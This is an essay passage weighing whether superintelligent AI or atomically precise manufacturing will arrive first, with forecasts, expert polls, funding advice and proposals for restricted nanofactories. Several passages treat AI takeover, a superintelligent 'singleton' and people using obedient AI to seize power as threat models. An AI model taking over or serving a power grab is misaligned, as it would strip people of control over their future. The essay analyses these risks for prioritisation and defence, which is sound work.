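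In 2014 Bostrom argued that the order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive might matter more than the date. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence.

Some invented numbers show both the strength of the argument and its main weakness. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of ending humanity's future whenever it comes, that nanotechnology without it has a 5 percent chance, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology completely. The chance of coming through both is then

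- superintelligence first: 0.80 = 80 percent
- nanotechnology first: 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent

But superintelligence might become safer if people had longer to prepare for it. If the extra time cut its risk from 20 percent to below about 16 percent, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first. Bostrom accepted this, and thought there were strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Cheaper computers from nanotechnology could raise the risk.

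The argument therefore supports developing AI before nanotechnology more strongly than it supports developing AI soon. Slowing nanotechnology down could achieve the same order, and this looks fairly easy while so few people are working on it.

Goertzel prefers the same order because he fears that nanotechnology could help make an AI takeoff dangerously fast. In a passage quoted by Umbrello and Baum, he calls for advanced AI as soon as possible "relative to the advancement of other powerful technologies", and gives nanotechnology and 3D printing as examples. This too is an argument about order, and delaying both technologies could be consistent with it if AI still came first.

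Umbrello and Baum object that Bostrom's argument assumes, without analysis, that APM would do more harm than good unless an AI guided it. Their own analysis leans towards APM being beneficial.

The objection only partly succeeds. Bostrom is concerned with existential risk, and a technology could improve most people's lives while adding a 5 percent chance of extinction. To defeat his argument, APM would have to remove more existential risk than it added. It might, for example, if cheap precision weapons persuaded the nuclear powers to disarm. People would then be safer with nanotechnology than without it while they waited for superintelligence, and the 5 percent in the example would be the wrong number.

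People might also be able to prepare defences without superintelligence. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written for the Foresight Institute, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect researchers to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it. They propose using the gap to design a worldwide defence in public. The defence would be a network of machines that watch one another, and many countries would agree to switch it on at the same time. They thought the most advanced nanotechnology was still decades away, so the gap could be long. If the plan worked, the dangerous period might never begin.

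Bostrom has since given a different reason for not waiting too long. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he weighs the danger of superintelligence against the chance that it would greatly extend the lives of everyone now alive, who will otherwise die within decades. On that basis, the best delay is typically between a few months and a few years. This reasoning would apply even if nanotechnology were impossible.

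### What experts guessed in 2008

The Oxford conference poll that Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 dates from a time when many people still ranked nanotechnology beside AI. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Danger | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
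| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |

The estimated risk from nanotechnology weapons was ten times the risk from accidents, which agrees with what Drexler and Phoenix had argued. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, as would be expected if an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For nanotechnology weapons, the estimated chance of extinction is half the chance of a billion deaths, which leaves a substantial chance of a war that kills a billion people but not everyone.

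But this is weak evidence about the real odds. The respondents were mainly academics who had chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophes, and they may not represent experts in general. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a blank because they thought the chance was zero. They also didn't ask how much of the nanotechnology risk would remain if advanced AI never arrived.

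Later forecasters no longer treated the two dangers as equal, and those on Metaculus thought AI was far more likely than nanotechnology to cause a global catastrophe. But they were answering a different question from the one in the 2008 poll, so we can't tell exactly how much opinion changed by comparing the two sets of numbers.

People concerned with existential risk also talked about nanotechnology much less after about 2010, and few publicly explained why. They may have learned something reassuring about nanotechnology, or they may just have become more worried about AI. In the second case, nanotechnology would be a smaller share of the total risk they saw, but no safer than before.

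### Working out what is left

Forecasts of arrival dates give a better handle on the question. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin estimated the two possible orders separately. There was a 1–2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. To get the chance that it would arrive by 2040 *after* transformative AI, Snodin multiplied three guesses:

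0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3 percent

Here 0.16 is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, 0.5 is the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at all, and 0.4 is the chance that, if both hold, AI leads to nanotechnology by the end of 2040. Snodin warned that the results were "very made up".

Other people's guesses about nanotechnology without AI vary widely. Daniel Eth, a former colleague of Snodin's, put the chance that it arrives by 2040 and before advanced AI at about 1 percent. One commenter thought the chance was below one in 10,000, because no existing research programme was on course to produce advanced nanotechnology by 2040. The commenter also argued that it would take several breakthroughs in a row, and that neither profit nor an arms race gave anyone a reason to fund them.

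Another commenter, who had worked with a relevant startup about 20 years earlier, thought people could probably build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in under ten years, but only with around a billion dollars and an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme. The commenter couldn't see what would bring the money and the experts together, except perhaps a new cold war. So much of the disagreement is about who would want nanotechnology enough to pay for it.

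Snodin replied that it is very hard to be 99.99 percent sure of anything like this. Snodin also said that nanotechnology might come first mainly because a very powerful, but not yet transformative, AI speeds up the science. So even the 1–2 percent estimate mostly covers cases where AI helps people develop nanotechnology.

Snodin's 16 percent for transformative AI now looks low. In late 2026, some forecasters think AI will probably outperform human experts at almost everything before 2030. More cautious forecasters give even odds by about 2040, or as late as 2050. Someone who mostly believes the short forecasts but leaves room for error might use 80 percent by 2040 as an input, and someone who expects AI to take until about 2040 might use 50 percent.

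If transformative AI is more likely to arrive by 2040, there is less chance for nanotechnology to get there without it. The simplest adjustment is to shrink Snodin's 1–2 percent in proportion to the chance that transformative AI does *not* arrive by 2040. In Snodin's forecast that chance was 84 percent. If it falls to 50 percent, the 1–2 percent becomes about 0.6–1.2 percent. Leaving the other guesses alone gives these results:

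| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology by 2040, without transformative AI first | Nanotechnology by 2040, after transformative AI | Share arriving without transformative AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin, 2022) | 1–2% | 3.2% | 24–38% |
| 50% | 0.6–1.2% | 10% | 6–11% |
| 80% | 0.2–0.5% | 16% | 1.5–3% |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Someone who accepted Snodin's figures in 2022 could reasonably have said that about a third of the chance of early nanotechnology was unrelated to transformative AI. With the shortest AI forecasts, that share falls to one in 30 or less. Someone who doesn't expect the chance of transformative AI to reach 50% until 2050 would be between the top two rows.

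The share falls partly because the total grows. From the top row to the bottom row, the chance of nanotechnology arriving without AI first falls by about three quarters, while the chance of it arriving after AI rises fivefold. The total chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 rises from 4–5 percent to about 16 percent. Someone who expects AI soon therefore has less reason to worry that nanotechnology will arrive before AI, but more reason to worry that it will arrive at all.

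The adjustment is crude because it leaves the 0.4 unchanged. If AI came in 2028 rather than 2038, it would have ten more years to develop nanotechnology before the deadline, so the 0.4 should rise too. Doubling it in the bottom row would double the chance of nanotechnology after AI to 32 percent and cut the final share to between 0.7 and 1.5 percent. All these shares also depend on the 1–2 percent estimate. With the sceptical commenter's figure of one in 10,000 instead, the share in the top row would be only about 0.3 percent.

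Stopping at 2040 also leaves out most of the possible futures. Snodin's median date for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible, is around 2110, and in 2013 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that something similar would take 100 to 300 years. On that timescale, nanotechnology is likely to come before advanced AI only if AI proves extremely difficult or governments prevent it for a very long time. A successful ban on advanced AI would reduce the risk from AI, but it would also give people more time to build nanofactories while there is no superintelligence to help defend against them.

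### From arrivals to catastrophes

These figures are all estimates of the chance that the technology arrives. Snodin doesn't say how likely it would then be to cause a catastrophe. The nearest estimate is a 70 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would have very dramatic effects if it came within 20 years and before transformative AI. Some of the effects Snodin had in mind would be good, such as safer weapons replacing nuclear ones.

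The share of the risk that doesn't depend on AI could therefore be quite different from the chance that nanotechnology arrives before AI. Suppose that early nanotechnology has a 3 percent chance of arriving before AI, and that it is ten times as likely to end humanity's future in that case because people have no superintelligence to build their defences. That case would then account for about 24 percent of the existential risk from nanotechnology. If AI mainly helped attackers, the same case would account for less than 3 percent of the risk.

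Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. It depends on whether advanced AI would make nanotechnology safer once people had both.

### Why "AI first" does not settle the matter

If a hostile AI ends humanity's future, nobody will be left to misuse nanotechnology. But if AI goes well, people may get nanofactories much sooner than they would have without AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists AI takeover as only one of many challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring. Others include new destructive technologies, such as nanotechnology and drone swarms, and a takeover by the people who control superintelligence.

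Some of those people might want nanotechnology weapons, and an obedient superintelligence would help build them. In that case, the danger would remain even though AI came first.

Bostrom's reassurance is strongest if superintelligence forms a "singleton", meaning a single decision-maker with no rivals. In 2014 he wrote that superintelligence would remove many of the risks of war and arms races, at least in that case. A singleton could prevent anyone from building a dangerous replicator. If several countries had superintelligences of similar ability, each could use its own to arm itself, and each would have reason to fear that a rival was getting ahead. But a singleton would also be dangerous if it served a tyrant, because nobody could remove the tyrant.

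Faster research would shorten only part of the dangerous period. Suppose that without AI, researchers would take ten years after the first dangerous replicators to develop adequate defences, and that AI makes research ten times as fast. Developing the defences would then take one year, but governments might still take several years to agree on a worldwide defence, build it and trust one another to run it. Attackers could also use the faster research, without waiting for anyone's agreement.

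Peterson and colleagues give a discouraging example from computer security. They say engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but hardly anyone uses them because a multi-trillion-dollar industry is already built on insecure systems and would be extremely difficult to replace. They expect people to respond to a major attack by putting even more effort into the familiar methods that don't work. Similarly, a superintelligence could design an excellent defence against nanotechnology weapons, but people could remain exposed if it were still up to them whether to build it.

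## What each answer implies for research priorities

In *Grey Goo Requires AI*, harsimony is more hopeful about what AI research could do alone. The post concludes that people should work on AI safety rather than nanotechnology, because solutions to the alignment problem "will immediately apply" to self-replicating machines. In the replies, harsimony extends this to replicators released on purpose, and thinks people could handle them with the same plan they use for malicious AI.

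The post also makes the simpler argument that dangerous AI will probably come first. That could be a good reason to work on AI risk even if alignment did nothing about replicators.

### How far alignment carries over

Alignment research would help most with the machine harsimony has in mind, a replicator with a powerful AI on board that decides where to go and what to consume. If researchers knew how to make an AI reliably pursue its designers' aims, they could presumably use the same methods on the replicator's AI.

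A simple replicator has no aims to align. Developers often align language models by training them on people's judgements of their answers, but a machine whose entire program is to move west and make a copy has nothing to train. Its designers would need checksums and an off switch, which are ordinary engineering safeguards.

Alignment also wouldn't stop a person from ordering a weapon. Developers can train AI models to refuse such requests, and many people would call that AI safety. But refusals protect people only if attackers need an AI's help and can't get it from a model that doesn't refuse. Someone who already has a weapon's data file and an unrestricted nanofactory doesn't need an AI's help.

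People would also have to find escaped replicators even if alignment were solved. Freitas's seabed machines would warm the water around them, and detecting the warming would require thermometers already in place there.

The plan for countering malicious AI may not work well for nanotechnology either. Inspectors might be able to track the hardware that advanced AI needs, as MIRI proposes, but a starter nanofactory would be far easier to hide.

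Research on governing AI may carry over to nanotechnology better than research on aligning it. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin expects work on nanotechnology, AI governance and biosecurity to share methods and findings, since all three try to make the arrival of a powerful technology go well. Someone who had worked out how rival states could verify an AI treaty could reuse some of that work for a nanofactory treaty, but would still need a specialist to explain how inspectors could recognize a hidden nanofactory.

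### Why dependence doesn't settle priority

Even if every nanotechnology catastrophe required AI, nanotechnology might deserve its own specialists. A pathogen that only an AI could design would be an AI risk in one sense, but people would still want biologists working on vaccines. Conversely, a risk that is independent of AI can deserve little extra work because it is tiny, enough people already work on it, or nobody can do much about it yet.

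80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, compares problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. A rough formula for this is

value of one more person ∝ (size of risk × tractability) / number of people already working on it

The formula assumes that each doubling of the workforce achieves about the same amount. Suppose that AI accounts for 10 percentage points of existential risk and has 10,000 people working on it, the upper limit of 80,000 Hours' estimate for the number of people reducing AI risks worldwide. Suppose also that nanotechnology without AI accounts for 0.1 points and has two people. If the two problems were equally tractable, one more person would do 50 times as much good on nanotechnology as on AI. This advantage would shrink as more people joined and disappear at about 100. If nanotechnology were only a fiftieth as tractable, two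 people would already be the right number.

The sizes of the risks are invented, and the formula is unreliable for tiny teams. But the example shows why a risk a hundred times smaller could still justify having a few people work on it. The nanotechnology risk's dependence on AI matters here only because it changes the formula's inputs. For example, if making AI safe would also remove most of the nanotechnology risk, specialists would have less left to do.

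Tractability is the weakest part of the case for nanotechnology work. Snodin concedes that "tangible interventions are notably absent right now". Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safer, although MIRI and others had published such agendas for AI.

### What the evaluators advised

Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation described several options for funders without recommending any. A funder could pay for meetings and studies to establish whether APM is feasible, support development of the technology to steer it, or just monitor progress and pay for more research as dangerous capabilities came closer.

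Another option was policy research on subjects such as arms control, surveillance and the effect of APM on AI. But the staff thought this might achieve little until more scientists agreed that the technology was possible, so waiting might be better. They also left open whether anything a funder could do at the time would reduce the risk directly, rather than just change the pace of development or improve forecasts.

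Snodin was more willing to start work on nanotechnology strategy. The 2022 essay very tentatively recommends that two or three people each spend at least half their time on it within three years, and suggests perhaps four full-time workers within five. But Snodin didn't want to shift a large amount of resources to the field. For a new researcher equally suited to several fields, Snodin would rank nanotechnology a bit below AI safety, AI governance and biological risk.

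In 2022, Snodin proposed asking well-informed people what they would do if they knew that advanced nanotechnology would arrive in 2032. Their answers might reveal something worth doing immediately, and would also give people a plan to keep in reserve. That date is now less than six years away, and if AI greatly speeds up research, the scenario may be less hypothetical than Snodin intended.

The 80,000 Hours profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which drew mainly on these two investigations, rated the problem "sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours thought at least two or three people should work on it full time, about twice Snodin's minimum. It also thought that people had more concrete ways to reduce the risk of pandemics, and that nuclear weapons and transformative AI were more likely to threaten humanity's existence.

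According to the profile, Snodin estimated that the equivalent of about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022. The figures in Snodin's own essay add up to slightly less, between 0.45 and 0.85 of a full-time person. Snodin expected to spend about a quarter of the following year on the subject, and thought the Foresight Institute had between 0.2 and 0.6 of a full-time worker in the area.

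### Whether the work can wait

The main argument for waiting is that people would probably see advanced nanotechnology coming. Snodin expects its development to look somewhat like AI's, with companies and universities working on it openly for many years. People might notice even a secret government project if the relevant academics suddenly stopped publishing.

Drexler made a similar argument in a 2014 conversation quoted in *Is nanotechnology such as APM important for EAs to work on*. He expected measurable signs of progress before the technology matured, including changes in the lattice sizes of the materials in intricate systems. He thought a secret project could in theory surprise people but was implausible "in the present climate", which was partly a judgement about the politics of 2014.

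The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a close observer would be very unlikely to be surprised by the arrival of advanced nanotechnology, unless there was a secret project. But Open Philanthropy's staff listed the length of the warning as an open question. A government could shorten it by designing weapons in advance, so that it could start making them as soon as it had a factory.

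How much warning people need depends on whether they can do the preparatory work in parallel. Suppose the first clear sign comes five years before dangerous nanofactories, and preparing for them takes four steps of two years each. A large team hired when the sign appears could finish in time if it can work on the steps simultaneously. But if each step depends on the one before, the work takes eight years regardless of the team's size, so it has to begin three years before the sign.

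Snodin thinks at least some of the work probably has to be done in sequence, because newcomers take time to learn the subject and somebody has to develop the basic concepts first. Being among the first to act once progress speeds up may also be an advantage. Snodin's compromise is to have a few people do the foundational work and watch for signs of faster progress, and to be ready to move many more people into the area.

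This works only if the people watching know what would change their minds. Snodin suggested identifying the main research groups, bottlenecks and possible breakthroughs in advance. The Canadian team's success in bonding carbon to silicon is the kind of surprise Snodin meant, but it doesn't bring a nanofactory close enough to justify hiring hundreds of people. Better triggers might be a molecular tool that researchers can recharge and reuse thousands of times, or a device that makes a working part for another device like itself.

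### Research that could speed up the danger

Studying how to make nanotechnology safe could also speed up its development. Snodin thinks people should avoid speeding it up for now, because the effects could be extremely good or extremely bad, and waiting could reveal more about which to expect. Snodin also thinks faster progress might be hard to reverse, since it might attract more researchers who would keep up the pace.

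So few people pay attention to advanced nanotechnology that even a small group could noticeably raise interest in it. Snodin particularly warns against emphasising its military uses, since this could encourage governments to develop them. Forecasting creates a similar problem, because to estimate when a nanofactory might arrive, researchers would have to work out the steps needed to build one, which might give a useful plan to somebody who wanted to build it.

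Feasibility studies have the same drawback. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about whether APM is possible, and how to develop it, was holding the field back. If he is right, a convincing study that found it possible would give funders a reason to take the danger seriously, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating it. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. If so, a study would speed up development less, though more funding might still speed it up. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

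Some questions are safer to study than others. Freitas's question of whether diamond-based replicators could work at outdoor temperatures matters a lot for grey goo, but a negative answer would hardly help anyone build a nanofactory. A detailed plan for getting from protein machines to stiff, dry ones would be much riskier to publish.

Snodin suggests that funders look for researchers who have good judgement and people they can turn to for advice. Funders could also ask researchers to agree not to share their work outside a trusted circle without approval. One reason is the "unilateralist's curse". If ten people each decide independently whether to publish something dangerous, one person who wrongly thinks it is safe is enough for it to get out. But secrecy has drawbacks, because researchers learn a lot from people who want to develop the technology, and outsiders can't correct mistakes they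 don't see.

### Nanofactories that can't make weapons

The clearest safety measure specific to nanotechnology is Drexler's proposal to restrict what a nanofactory can make.

There are at least two ways to restrict what a factory can make. Its software could accept only data files that a regulator had approved and digitally signed. This would let one machine make many products, but an owner who broke into the software could remove the restriction. Alternatively, designers could limit the machinery itself. A factory with only the tools to make solar panels couldn't make a uranium centrifuge, whatever file its owner gave it. But people would then need different factories for different goods, and would lose much of the versatility that makes APM attractive.

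Under either answer, someone has to decide what counts as a weapon. A tiny flying robot that injects medicine could also inject poison. An owner might make harmless-looking parts in separate batches and assemble them by hand.

The most important thing to prohibit would be an unrestricted nanofactory, or the parts for one. The safest rule might be to bar ordinary nanofactories from making other nanofactories, so that only a few closely inspected sites could supply them. This would give up the rapid doubling that makes the technology so productive, but that doubling also causes much of the danger.

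These restrictions would be far more useful against terrorists than against governments, which would probably keep unrestricted factories for themselves. Rival states would still need treaties and inspections. The restrictions would also have to be in place before unrestricted factories spread, which is a reason to develop their basic principles early. Most of the engineering would have to wait, since nobody yet knows how a real nanofactory would work.

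### Why attention fell

*Why won't nanotech kill us all?* (Bouchard, 2023) asked why people no longer feared nanotechnology, which had been among the most feared existential risks fifteen years earlier. The blogger titotal, who had corresponded with the experimenter on the nanofactory project, replied that research had stalled around 2010 and that, as far as titotal knew, nobody had made another major attempt.

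The halt in experiments was a good reason to worry less about nanotechnology, but the Canadian results have weakened it. Anyone who dismissed the risk for that reason should probably reconsider.

The field may also have damaged its own prospects. Coefficient Giving's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* compares Drexler's kind of nanotechnology with cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Supporters of both wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the scientists whose help they most needed. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected it had brought in a lot of money. They then worked to keep the newcomers out. When the US government set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, it largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

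The study stresses that this explanation is very uncertain, and that doubts about feasibility might completely explain the slow growth. Some of Drexler's supporters offer a harsher explanation, that materials scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" and discredited its original meaning to win government funding. This is hard to test, and it appeals to supporters partly because it means nothing was wrong with the idea.

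AI was also improving quickly while nanotechnology was not. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI among its top problems since 2016. Few people work on existential risks, so many of them may have moved to AI because that danger seemed closer.

Some of these explanations justify more reassurance than others. A barrier in the chemistry might be permanent, but a quarrel over status and funding would only delay the technology until somebody else paid for it.

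### Advice since 2025

80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on helping people manage the transition to artificial general intelligence, and no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. It warns that its views on those problems will probably become outdated. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), published that June, describes several new entries about AI, including small groups using it to seize power, but doesn't mention nanotechnology.

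The revised list does include the danger that malicious people will use AI to create catastrophic new weapons. That would cover a nanotechnology weapon only if AI was used to design it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still has the 2015 investigation on its website, with a note that some of the content may be outdated. In 2022, Snodin and Marie Davidsen Buhl, then colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made it easier for newcomers to get started by publishing *A new database of nanotechnology strategy resources*, which lists more than 40 articles. But the Future of Humanity Institute, where Snodin did much of the work for the essay, closed in 2024. It is unclear how many people work on nanotechnology strategy now, or whether the field ever reached the two or three part-time researchers that Snodin wanted by 2025.

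Nanotechnology has reappeared in writing about what happens after AI speeds up research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people could use APM to make other destructive technologies, including new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. The paper argues that not everything depends on alignment, because some dangers could arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only if people start on them before then.

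According to the paper, AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If nanotechnology sped up by a factor of ten, twenty years of visible development would take two. Laboratory work might speed up less than that, since the paper predicts that slow or expensive experiments will hold some fields back, but governments might speed up even less. The paper compares this to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

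This weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't follow that people should do much more technical work on nanotechnology today. In its profile, 80,000 Hours doubted that such work would still be relevant if automated research produced the technology, and Snodin suspected that it would be much less useful after transformative AI. Work on questions such as who may own an unrestricted nanofactory and how rival states could inspect one another's nanofactories is more likely to stay useful, because it doesn't depend on the details of the machinery.

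How much warning people get may also depend on whether AI develops nanofactories before or after it transforms ordinary industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally APM arrives. In that case, governments would have some practice at controlling self-copying factories and would probably already have had to regulate them.

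*The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that, with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology, the world's stock of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. But it adds that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, without an industrial explosion first. Governments would then have to deal with nanofactories without any experience of managing a slower change.
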